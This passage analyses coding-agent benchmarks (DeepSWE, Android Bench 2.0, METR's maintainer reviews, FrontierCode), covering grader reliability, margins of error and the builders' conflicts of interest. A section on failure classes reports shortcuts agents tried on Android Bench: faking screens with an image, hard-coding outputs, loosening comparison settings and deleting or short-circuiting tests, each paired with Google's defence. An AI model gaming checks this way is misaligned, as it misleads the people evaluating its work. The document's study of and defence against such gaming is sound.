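The graders are programs written by hand for each task. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* explains that they check what the code does and accept any internal structure. For example, if a function has to run a user's code and wait for it to finish, a test can supply code that takes 10 milliseconds and check that the function waited, regardless of which helper functions the agent wrote. In Datacurve's audit, these graders accepted a wrong patch in 0.3% of attempts and rejected a correct one in 1.1%.

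At launch, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro, solved no tasks. Scores spanned 70 points, compared with 30 for the same models on SWE-Bench Pro. More reliable grading would widen the range, as the formula above shows, but tasks that are too hard for weaker models would too, so the range alone doesn't show which was responsible.

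SWE-Bench Pro's instructions told agents not to modify any tests, which also affected how they worked. Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 18%, while on DeepSWE, which gives no such instruction, both did so in more than 80%. The instruction may have lowered SWE-Bench Pro scores. In Dan and colleagues' experiments with three other models, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving a task. Their revised version of the benchmark omits the instruction.

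### Datacurve's interest in the result

Datacurve sells training data for coding models, so it benefits when AI companies believe that their models still have a lot to learn and that Datacurve knows how to measure it. Its audit also criticised a benchmark from Scale AI, which serves the same companies. At least one of Datacurve's marketing claims is wrong. Its website describes SWE-Bench Pro's tasks as changes to a single file, but they change more than four files on average.

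Still, others have confirmed DeepSWE's main criticism of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI found the same kinds of faults with a different method, and Scale AI's staff, who had reason to defend the benchmark, repaired or removed two thirds of its tasks. The claim that DeepSWE's own graders are almost never wrong has less outside support.

### Outside checks of DeepSWE

For *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each reference solution through its own grader a few days after DeepSWE launched. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a component that the harness needs. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when rerun one at a time. Kim did not determine the cause, which could be broken tasks, flaky tests, or a change in the environment since Datacurve built it.

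In November, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported a harder check in *Veritas*. They also found four reference solutions that did not get full marks, and excluded three more tasks because the verdict changed between runs. For each of the other 106 tasks, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution and graded what was left. In 36 tasks (34%), at least one incomplete patch still got full marks.

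This is compatible with Datacurve's 0.3%, because Zhang and colleagues looked for any gap in a grader, while Datacurve counted how often agents' incorrect patches passed. An agent may never make the omission that a grader misses. Some of the removed blocks may also have had no effect on the program's behavior. When the researchers removed single lines, the graders for 50 tasks accepted an incomplete patch, but in at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was only a comment or documentation. Zhang and colleagues still considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest of those they examined. But training a model on these tasks would be riskier than testing one on them, because training could reward the model for finding the gaps.

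### Version 1.1 and current scores

Datacurve released version 1.1 of DeepSWE in June 2026. It keeps the same tasks, but the grader now applies the agent's patch in a clean container, and all project history except the starting point is removed. On 20 June, the leaderboard of DeepSWE (2026) showed Claude Fable 5 in first place with 70%, at an average cost of $21.63 per task, and GPT-5.5 with 67% at $7.23.

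Scores have risen since then. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists these among the results up to November:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | Datacurve |

Datacurve runs every model four times in the same simple harness. The other companies tested their own models, and not all of them name the harness they used. The ten highest scores on the list are between 73.7% and 79.0%. With 113 tasks, a score of 75% has a margin of error of up to 8 points either way, so it is now hard to separate the leading models by their DeepSWE scores, the same problem Datacurve had criticised in SWE-Bench Pro.

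GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically tied on DeepSWE, but on the 51 hard tasks from the revised SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30. The two models ran in different harnesses on these tasks, with a limit of 50 minutes per task. The time limit can explain at most 13 of Gemini's 33 failures on the full set, so the difference probably also depends on the harness and on which tasks the builders chose.

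## Android Bench 2.0, from September 2026

By August 2026 the best models were solving more than 90% of the tasks in Android Bench 1.0, and the gaps between their scores were smaller than the margin of error. Google released version 2.0 on 16 September, with tasks that would take an engineer several days to a week. On the latest leaderboard, dated 11 November, the best agent passed 40% of its attempts.

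Google replaced version 1.0 partly because of its high scores. Its tasks also required only small code changes, with a median of 32 lines in one or two files. A patch either passed or failed, so an agent got no credit for finishing most of a difficult task. The tests also did not check what the app looked like.

Every model in version 1.0 ran in the same simple harness, but most models in version 2.0 run in their own company's coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Antigravity. The tasks need a machine with at least 16 processor cores, 72 GB of memory and 500 GB of storage, which is two to four times the minimum for version 1.0.

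### Thirty tasks from eleven apps

| Group | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New app | 9 | Build parts of Food Vibes, a food-delivery app, from pictures of the design | 1,200–5,500 lines in 20–70 files |
| Migrations | 13 | Replace a library or an old way of building the app | 200–8,200 lines in 5–294 files |
| New features | 6 | Add a feature, such as picture-in-picture video, to an existing app | 400–2,200 lines in 4–60 files |
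| Conversions | 2 | Rebuild a cross-platform app as a native Android app | All screens, navigation and data storage |

A migration changes an app's code but should keep its behavior the same. In one task, the agent replaces Retrofit, the library that the podcast player Pocket Casts uses for network requests, with a newer one called Ktor. In several others, it rewrites screens of the messaging app Signal in Jetpack Compose. The conversions start from the habit tracker Habo, written in Flutter, and the Bitcoin wallet BlueWallet, written in React Native. Both toolkits are for making one app that runs on Android and iPhones.

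These numbers come from Google's methodology, which differs slightly from its leaderboards. The leaderboards list ten new-app tasks and five new features, probably because Google grouped a small book-search app differently there. The methodology also mentions home-screen widgets and smartwatch apps, but neither is among the leaderboards' 30 tasks, so Google may have replaced some tasks.

### Guards against memorised answers

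Most version 1.0 tasks came from public pull requests, but for version 2.0 Google chose work with no public solution. Food Vibes is an internal app that Google has never published. The projects had not made the migrations themselves, which were often to library versions that had only recently become stable. Neither of the two converted apps has ever had a native Android version. Google also keeps the tasks private and reads records of the agents' steps to see whether they looked up outside code.

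This is much stronger protection than the canary strings in version 1.0. It may weaken, because Signal or the password manager Bitwarden could make one of these migrations and publish the result. As with other private benchmarks, the companies that operate the models also receive the instructions and code. Since Google owns Food Vibes and trains Gemini, outsiders have to trust it to keep Food Vibes out of Gemini's training.

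### How the grader works

Google's grader combines several methods. If a task asked for a new screen in the expense app where users can set a monthly budget, each method would catch a different fault.

- **Instrumentation tests** would type in a budget of 200, tap "Save" and check what the app shows. Google avoids unit tests for new work because they depend too much on the code's structure.
- **Database inspection** would open the app's stored data and look for the 200. This catches a screen that displays the number but never saves it. The agent can write the saving code however it likes, provided the test can find the right table.
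- **Checks at the app's edges** record what the app sends out, such as network requests and intents, which are messages that ask another app or another part of the same app to do something.
- **Old tests** from the project run again to show whether the new screen has broken anything.
- **A scripted walk** opens one screen after another on the emulator. At each stop it saves a screenshot and the accessibility data, which is the description of buttons and labels that Android gives to screen readers.

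Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then compares each screenshot from the walk with a reference image and gives a score from 0 to 1 with reasons. It also reads the accessibility data to check that the buttons are real, large enough to tap and correctly labelled. Without this second check, an agent could get a good visual score by displaying a picture of the finished screen.

Expert Android engineers reviewed the instructions and tests in nine rounds. In each round, Google ran the tests on solutions from several model families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. When working code failed because a test was too rigid, Google rewrote the test to check what the app does. The engineers also removed instructions that gave away the structure of the code, and they removed tests for behaviour that wasn't in the instructions.

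### Why Google uses a judging model

Programmers usually test how a screen looks by comparing it with a saved image, pixel by pixel. Google found that this did not work for agents' solutions. The clock and battery symbol at the top of the screen change between runs, and the edges of letters can be drawn slightly differently. On correct screens, up to 47.5% of the pixels differed from the saved image. A limit loose enough to accept such a screen would also accept one with a missing button.

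To check the judge, Google ran it 360 times and found that it always gave the same score when it judged the same thing again. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its scores are right. Google says that Gemini ignored harmless differences and lowered the score for missing parts of the layout, but it gives no error rates. The methodology does not report a test of accuracy, which would compare the judge's scores with those of several designers or Android engineers on the same screens, including screens with small deliberate faults.

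The judge's accuracy matters because an attempt passes only with a perfect score, including the visual part. If Gemini wrongly takes off a few hundredths, a correct solution fails.

### The completion rate

The pass rate is the main score. Google also reports a completion rate from 0 to 1 for how much of a task an agent finished:

$$\text{completion rate} = (w_f S_f + w_r S_r + w_q S_q + w_v S_v)\times \text{penalties}.$$

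The four S scores measure whether the new code works (f), the old tests still pass (r, for regression), the agent followed explicit requirements such as library versions (q), and the screens look right (v). Task writers choose the weights w, which are scaled to add up to 1. Without weights, an agent working on a project with thousands of old tests would get most of its points for code it never touched.

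Google gives the example of converting a Flutter app. The app had no Android tests beforehand, so there is no regression score. The other three weights, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to 1.5, and dividing each by 1.5 gives its share of the total.

| Part | Weight | Share of the total weight × score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.0 | 0.6667 × 0.8291 | 0.5528 |
| Functional | 0.3 | 0.2000 × 1 | 0.2000 |
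| Requirements | 0.2 | 0.1333 × 1 | 0.1333 |
| Total | 1.5 | | 0.8861 |

There were no penalties, so the completion rate is 0.8861. The app passed every functional test and met every explicit requirement. It failed only on its visual score, which depends on Gemini.

If the agent had used an outdated technique, such as the old method of finding a button by its identifier in a task that requires Compose, Google would have multiplied the total by 0.5:

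$$0.8861 \times 0.5 \approx 0.443.$$

The penalty subtracts more from a good solution's score than from a poor one's. It takes 0.443 from this run but would take only 0.20 from a run that earned 0.40.

Other penalties multiply the score by 0 if the app does not build, the agent cheats, or a supposedly native app still contains Flutter or JavaScript files. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts to convert Signal's image-loading code from Java to Kotlin. Four passed and one did not build, so its average completion was 80%, according to Google's leaderboard. A single typing error may have caused the failure. An agent that changed nothing might have scored higher than the failed attempt, because the old app still builds and passes its old tests.

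### Why agents finish most of a task but rarely pass

On the November leaderboard, nine agents have completion rates between 81% and 86% but pass rates between 21% and 40%. Part of the reason is that small chances of missing each requirement add up over a whole task. If a task had 20 separate requirements and an agent met each one 95% of the time, it would meet 95% of them on average but all 20 in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its attempts.

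Google also replayed the agents' steps and found that they often got about 80% of the way early on and then stopped making progress. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84% of the Flutter conversion in 94 steps. It spent another 121 steps getting to 86% and never added the statistics screen or the dark theme.

The apps usually look finished at this point, and the remaining faults are ones that an experienced engineer would look for in a review:

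- Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each built a news widget for the phone's home screen and scored 86%. Both read the latest news once, outside the code that redraws the widget, so the widget never updates.
- GPT-6 Astra added video to a news app and scored 88%. It did not release the player when the video scrolled off the screen, so the video keeps playing in the background.
- GPT-6 Astra also rewrote a Signal profile screen and scored 90%. If the user rotates the phone, the text they have typed disappears. This is the same bug as in the expense form.
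- Opus 5 changed more than 200 files to move Bitwarden to a new navigation library and scored 95%. All the tests passed, but the screens stutter when they close because their exit animations are missing.

The work left after an 88% completion rate can be more or less than 12% of the total, because some faults take longer to fix than others. Releasing a video player may take one line of code, while adding a missing statistics screen could take a day. The user also has to find the fault first, and the one in the news widget appears only when there is new news.

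The completion rate also averages passing and failing attempts together. Claude Opus 5.5's 85.6% in November covers 56 attempts that passed and 94 that failed, and the failed attempts averaged 77% completion.

### Results by type of task

Google publishes the number of passes for every task. The table combines the results of the five agents with the highest pass rates on 11 November. Each agent attempted every task five times. The groups are those on the leaderboard.

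| Group | Tasks | Attempts that passed | Pass rate | Average completion (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 5 | 64 of 125 | 51% | 91% |
| New apps | 10 | 82 of 250 | 33% | 85% |
| Migrations | 13 | 97 of 325 | 30% | 78% |
| Conversions | 2 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 68% |

These agents almost always produced an app that builds. Only 4 of their 505 failures were build failures. A year earlier, more than half of GPT-5's first attempts in AppForge did not build, though GPT-5 had to write each app without trying it out.

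Results differ more within groups than between them. All 25 attempts to give Bitwarden's settings a two-pane layout passed, as did 23 of the 25 attempts to convert Signal's image-loading code to Kotlin. No attempt to move one of WordPress's screens to Compose passed. Google says agents do well when the same rule applies in every file, even across 75 to 125 files. They do worse when a new library works differently from the old one, because one change causes errors in many places and the models have seen few examples of the new library.

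Opus 5.5 passed the BlueWallet conversion in three of five attempts in early October, and in two of five when Google retested it later that month. The statement in Google's methodology that no model has passed a conversion is therefore out of date. No agent with published task results has passed the Habo conversion, although GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 99% on it.

Habo is one of ten tasks that failed all 70 attempts across 14 sets of results: all ten sets on the 6 October leaderboard and four newer ones from the top of the November leaderboard. Some of these tasks may just be hard, but the scores on others look odd. One task is to move the logic behind the screens of Fossify, a file manager, into ViewModels. Ten of the 14 sets have an average completion between 93% and 95% on it. So many similar scores suggest that the agents all fail the same check. They may all miss the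 same detail, or the check may reject correct solutions.

The results for the screen where a Signal user enters a phone number are even stranger. Eight of the 14 sets of results, including both of Opus 5.5's, average exactly 11%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is last on the November leaderboard, averages 71%. Perhaps the stronger agents arrange the screen in a way that the test cannot handle. OpenAI found many faulty tests among the tasks that models kept failing in SWE-bench Verified, so Google should check these ten tasks first.

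### Failure classes and shortcuts

Google sorts failures into classes it adapted from DeepSWE. Eleven cover model errors, including building the wrong thing, missing a requirement, calling a function that does not exist, repeating the same actions and giving up. Three cover faults in the benchmark: bad instructions, bad tests, and technical problems such as a crashed emulator. Cheating is a separate class.

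These classes could help show whether the Fossify test is fair, but Google has not published the number of failures in each. The leaderboard lists only short reasons such as "failed tests" and "failed validation". For the five leading agents, "failed validation" appears only on Food Vibes tasks, where it accounts for 123 of 152 failures. Those tasks start from pictures of the design, so the label may often mean that Gemini found a fault with the screens. It must cover other checks too, because some weaker agents also failed validation on a migration from Hilt to Koin, and neither library has much to do with how an app looks.

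Google has seen agents try several shortcuts and has added a defence against each:

| Shortcut | Defence |
|---|---|
| Cover the screen with a picture of the finished design | Read the accessibility data and vary the screen size |
| Return fixed data whatever the user types | Insert random text during the test |
| Change the settings of the image comparison so that it accepts larger differences | Restore the test files before grading |
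| Delete tests or make them stop early | Hide the test files or restore them before grading |
| Include ready-compiled code to avoid rewriting the source | Inspect the code with a program and a language model |
| Wrap the old library in a thin layer and present it as the new one | Search the code for forbidden functions and apply a penalty |

Random text is a particularly good defence because an agent can't prepare an answer to it. Detecting a wrapped library is harder, since programmers also write thin layers around libraries for good reasons. Google does not say how often agents tried these shortcuts or how many attempts it marked as failed for cheating.

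### The leaderboards from September to November

Before 5 October, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 28.0%, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had 3.3%, according to Google's archive. Claude Opus 5.5 then took the lead with 32.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it on 26 October with 40.0%. Sonnet 5.5 still led on 11 November, and the table shows 12 of the 17 agents on the leaderboard from that date. The word in brackets is the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. Time and cost are for one attempt at all 30 tasks.

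| Model | Harness | Pass rate | 95% interval | Completion | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 40.0% | 24.0–56.0% | 80.9% | 70.7 | $1,574.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Claude Code | 37.3% | 22.0–52.0% | 85.6% | 56.6 | $1,150.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Codex | 29.3% | 15.3–42.7% | 82.8% | 26.6 | $99.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (max) | Codex | 28.7% | 14.0–42.7% | 81.1% | 18.7 | $178.30 |
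| GPT-6 Astra (high) | Codex | 28.0% | 13.3–42.0% | 82.2% | 7.9 | $375.70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (max) | Kimi Code | 24.0% | 12.0–37.3% | 82.3% | 27.4 | $317.40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Antigravity | 23.3% | 11.3–36.7% | 83.7% | 31.0 | $183.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | Claude Code | 22.7% | 10.7–36.0% | 82.4% | 22.2 | $492.60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Antigravity | 21.3% | 10.0–33.3% | 81.8% | 52.8 | $267.60 |
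| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (high) | OpenCode | 17.3% | 6.7–28.7% | 71.2% | 12.0 | $9.90 |
| GPT-6 Luna (default) | Codex | 10.7% | 4.0–17.3% | 53.2% | 6.2 | $5.30 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (default) | Antigravity | 7.3% | 1.3–14.7% | 50.1% | 9.9 | $26.00 |

Sonnet 5.5 passes about 12 tasks per run, at $131 per passed task. GPT-6.1 Sol passes about nine, at $11 each. GPT-6.1 Sol has the higher completion rate, so giving up early doesn't explain its lower cost. Google notes that prices change and that the times include network delays.

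Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each passed 15 of the tasks at least once in five attempts. Opus 5.5 passed eight of them every time, while Sonnet 5.5 passed four every time. Someone who plans to use the first attempt without checking it carefully might therefore prefer Opus 5.5 for tasks like those eight, even if another agent has a higher pass rate.

More reasoning is expensive and may not help much. Google first tested Opus 5.5 at an unstated effort setting, for $215.40 per run. At the "max" setting, a run cost more than five times as much and took almost four times as long, while the pass rate rose from 32.7% to 37.3%, according to Google's archive. The increase amounts to seven more passes in 150 attempts. Chance variation between attempts alone gives this difference a margin of error of about 6 points, so the extra effort may not have helped at all. Some tasks improved and others got worse.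 One Food Vibes screen went from no passes to five, while Bitwarden's Hilt-to-Koin migration went from four passes to none.

The models are also hard to compare because some ran at "max" effort and others at "high" or "default". They ran in different harnesses too, and each model on the October and November leaderboards appears in only one, so nobody can separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Google nevertheless says that testing several coding tools shows how harness design affects results.

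### What 30 tasks can show

With so few tasks, the margins of error are very wide. The interval for Sonnet 5.5 runs from 24% to 56% and overlaps with that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which passed only 17.3% of its attempts. Comparing two agents task by task is more precise. By this method, Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and GPT-6 Astra by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 13. Sonnet 5.5 is probably better than GPT-6 Astra on tasks like these, but the evidence is not conclusive.

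Even these margins are probably too small. They are calculated as if the 30 tasks were independent samples of Android work, but 24 of them come from five apps. Nine are parts of Food Vibes, and five each come from Signal and the news app Now in Android. If an agent handles Signal's old code badly, it may fail several tasks for the same reason. A company whose app resembles none of the five will probably get different results.

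The leaderboard of 26 October also shows how much a single run can affect a model's score. Google removed one of Qwen3.8 Max's five runs without giving a reason, and the model's pass rate fell from 14.0% to 12.5%. The removed run had passed six of the 30 tasks, while the other runs passed fewer than four on average.

### Simulated phones and scripted walks

All the tasks run on emulators with simulated cameras and Bluetooth devices, and the apps connect to simulated servers on the same machine. Google acknowledges that the results don't show how an agent handles a slow or broken connection. For example, a food-delivery app could pass and still freeze when a customer loses signal in a lift. Google plans to add more tasks for foldable phones, large screens and cars.

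The scripted walks can also exaggerate a small fault. In the conversions, the script follows a fixed route through the app, so if the agent leaves out the first navigation button, the script can't reach the screens behind it. The agent then loses the visual points for all of those screens, even if they are perfect. Google lists this as a known limitation.

It may explain some surprisingly low scores. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0% on the BlueWallet conversion, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 99%. The leaderboard shows only that all five of Sonnet 5.5's attempts failed tests. A crash at the start, a blocked walk or leftover JavaScript files could each produce such a score, and someone choosing a tool would judge these failures very differently.

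### A company that ranks its own models

Google chooses the tasks, writes the tests, supplies the judge and competes on the leaderboard. It also aims to encourage its recommended ways of building apps, so the benchmark partly measures how well agents follow Google's advice.

The rankings show no obvious favouritism towards Google's models. Gemini 4 Argon entered in sixth place on 26 October with 21.3%, about half of Sonnet 5.5's pass rate. In *Google says Gemini 4 Argon ranks well behind Claude and GPT-6*, Schoon (2026) reported the result as a clear defeat for Google's model. That is a fair description of the comparison with Sonnet 5.5, but Argon trailed GPT-6 Astra by only 6.7 points, or ten attempts out of 150, which is well within the margin of error. By 11 November Argon had fallen to ninth, and Google's best model was Gemini 4 Carbon in seventh place.

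A low rank rules out only a large advantage. Gemini 3.5 Flash could still score screens designed by another Gemini model slightly too high or too low. Because a pass requires full marks, even a small bias in their favor could turn some failures into passes. Google could test this by having models from other companies and some human designers grade the same screenshots without knowing which agent made them.

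In response to concerns about fairness, Google says it checked the tests against solutions from several companies' models and rewrote any tests that were too rigid. This should make the instrumentation tests fairer, but it does not show that the judge is impartial.

The tasks, the tests and the agents' patches are private, so outsiders cannot audit the tests or the judge as they audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Google says it is considering how to make the tasks available without contaminating them. It could start by letting a few independent engineers examine the ten tasks that no agent has passed, or by publishing the tests for an old task whenever it adds a new one.

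## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes, 2025 and 2026

In Android Bench 2.0, agents left faults that an experienced engineer would look for in a code review, such as a video that keeps playing when it is off the screen. Most benchmarks include no such review and count a patch as a success if it passes the hidden tests, even if no maintainer would merge it (add it to the project's code).

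In the expense app, the hidden test would pass even if the agent's code had any of three problems. The agent might copy the whole form into a new file and fix the rotation bug only in the copy, which preserves the text but leaves the project with two forms to keep in sync. It might write no test, so that nobody notices if the bug returns. It might also save the typed note where other apps can read it.

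### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each issue had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

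| Fault | In the 11 patches that failed the tests | In the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Except in the first row, the patches that passed had nearly as many faults as those that failed. METR estimated that a programmer would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough, and the original programmers did not make them.

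Four passing patches are too few to show how often maintainers would accept such code. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of finding none among four. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they did not grade any human patches for comparison. Both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation, so other projects might have accepted the same patches.

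### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

METR (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses in a second study, published in March. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 agent patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

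The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They could not run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This made the review more lenient than a normal one.

METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent whose patches were accepted for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. This treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate anyone could expect from these reviewers.

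On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 points higher than their scores from maintainers before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and wrote acceptable patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If the true rate were 55%, the average gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. Chance in the control group is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

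### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or contained a bug. Others fixed it but broke something else. Both groups are false passes like those earlier audits of SWE-bench had found. The remaining patches mostly worked but were too long, ignored the project's conventions or had other quality problems.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality with Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code was well below the Anthropic models' in quality.

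The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap could mean that agents write worse code for it or that its reviewer was stricter.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an agent fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes when tests judged success and 8 minutes when maintainers did. The exact lengths are uncertain because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

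The study gives much weaker evidence on whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference mostly disappears if only the best model at each date is included, and for scikit-learn the scores from maintainers rose faster.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality faults. The study used a single harness, and its newest model dates from 2025. Later models may do better, but their higher SWE-bench scores are not evidence of this, because those scores come from the same kind of tests.

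### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Hiring maintainers to read every new model's patches would be slow. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote down their standards in advance. The company Cognition released version 1.0 in June, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The full set therefore took at least 6,000 hours, more than twice the estimate for screening SWE-bench Verified.

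The instructions are short, about a third the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, and come with the project's general rules for tests and style. The grader then checks several things:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code builds and follows formatting rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are useful | They must fail on the old code |
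| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion |

The third check can still let a poor test through, because any test that calls a newly written function will fail on the old code, whatever else it tests.

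For open-ended tasks, a language model can also edit the hidden tests to fit the patch, for example by replacing a function name. The tests for Verified's pylint task import a helper that the issue never names, so such edits could have let correct solutions pass. The risk is that the model edits a test so that an incorrect patch passes.

Each maintainer marks some criteria as blocking, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that fails them. The others carry weights:

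$$
\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocking criterion,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{weight of the criteria it meets}}{\text{weight of all criteria}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

For the expense form, losing the text would be a blocking fault, while an unclear variable name might reduce the score by a tenth. FrontierCode also has a pass rate, which is the share of patches that meet all the blocking criteria.

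One task shows how strict a blocking criterion can be. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output, `std::cerr`. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails because if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of those warnings would go there.

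A maintainer could reasonably object to this, and no ordinary test would detect it. But a maintainer would probably ask for a correction that takes a few minutes, whereas FrontierCode gives the code a score of zero. As in METR's study, the agent gets no chance to respond. The criterion also relies on the maintainer's guess about future changes. EvoWeb, in which agents modify the same web applications through a series of requests, comes closer to testing how easily code can be changed later.

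To look for gaps in the grading, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a good solution that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the announcement they apply the 81% to all grading errors, including false failures.

### From version 1.0 to 2.0

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at launch, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 added a rule that gives a run a score of zero if the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

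Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed on 27 October. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. The tasks include security fixes and speed improvements. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

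| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

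The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. On version 1.1, whose main score covers 100 tasks, a score near 50% can have a margin of error of almost 10 points, so most of the eight models were hard to tell apart. On version 2.0, two models are clearly ahead of the other six, but neither of the two is clearly ahead of the other.

A stricter standard can widen or narrow the gap between agents' scores. Suppose one agent meets each blocking criterion 98% of the time, another does so 95% of the time, and the criteria are independent. With 7 criteria per task, they pass 87% and 70% of tasks. With 10, they pass 82% and 60%, so the gap grows from 17 points to 22. With 100, they pass 13% and 1%, so the gap shrinks.

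Version 1.0 followed this pattern as its tasks became harder. Opus 4.8 led the open model Kimi K2.6 by about 15 points on all the tasks, 18 on the hardest 100 and 10 on the hardest 50. In version 2.0, Cognition made the tasks larger and the criteria stricter, so the results do not show how much of the wider range of scores comes from the stricter criteria.

### Cognition's interest in the result

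Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and also ranks its own models. In September 2026, it advertised in *Introducing SWE-2* that SWE-2 had come within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at 64% lower cost. The same announcement gives Terminal-Bench 4 scores of 27.3% for SWE-2 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

Seven weeks later, version 2.0 moved SWE-2 from third to sixth among the eight models. The scores don't support the idea that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. That lead should have shrunk if the training had taught SWE-2 only to satisfy the old criteria.

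Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, and Epoch AI takes the version 1.1 scores from Cognition instead of running the benchmark itself. The models also ran in different harnesses, including Devin. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

### How far reviewers agree

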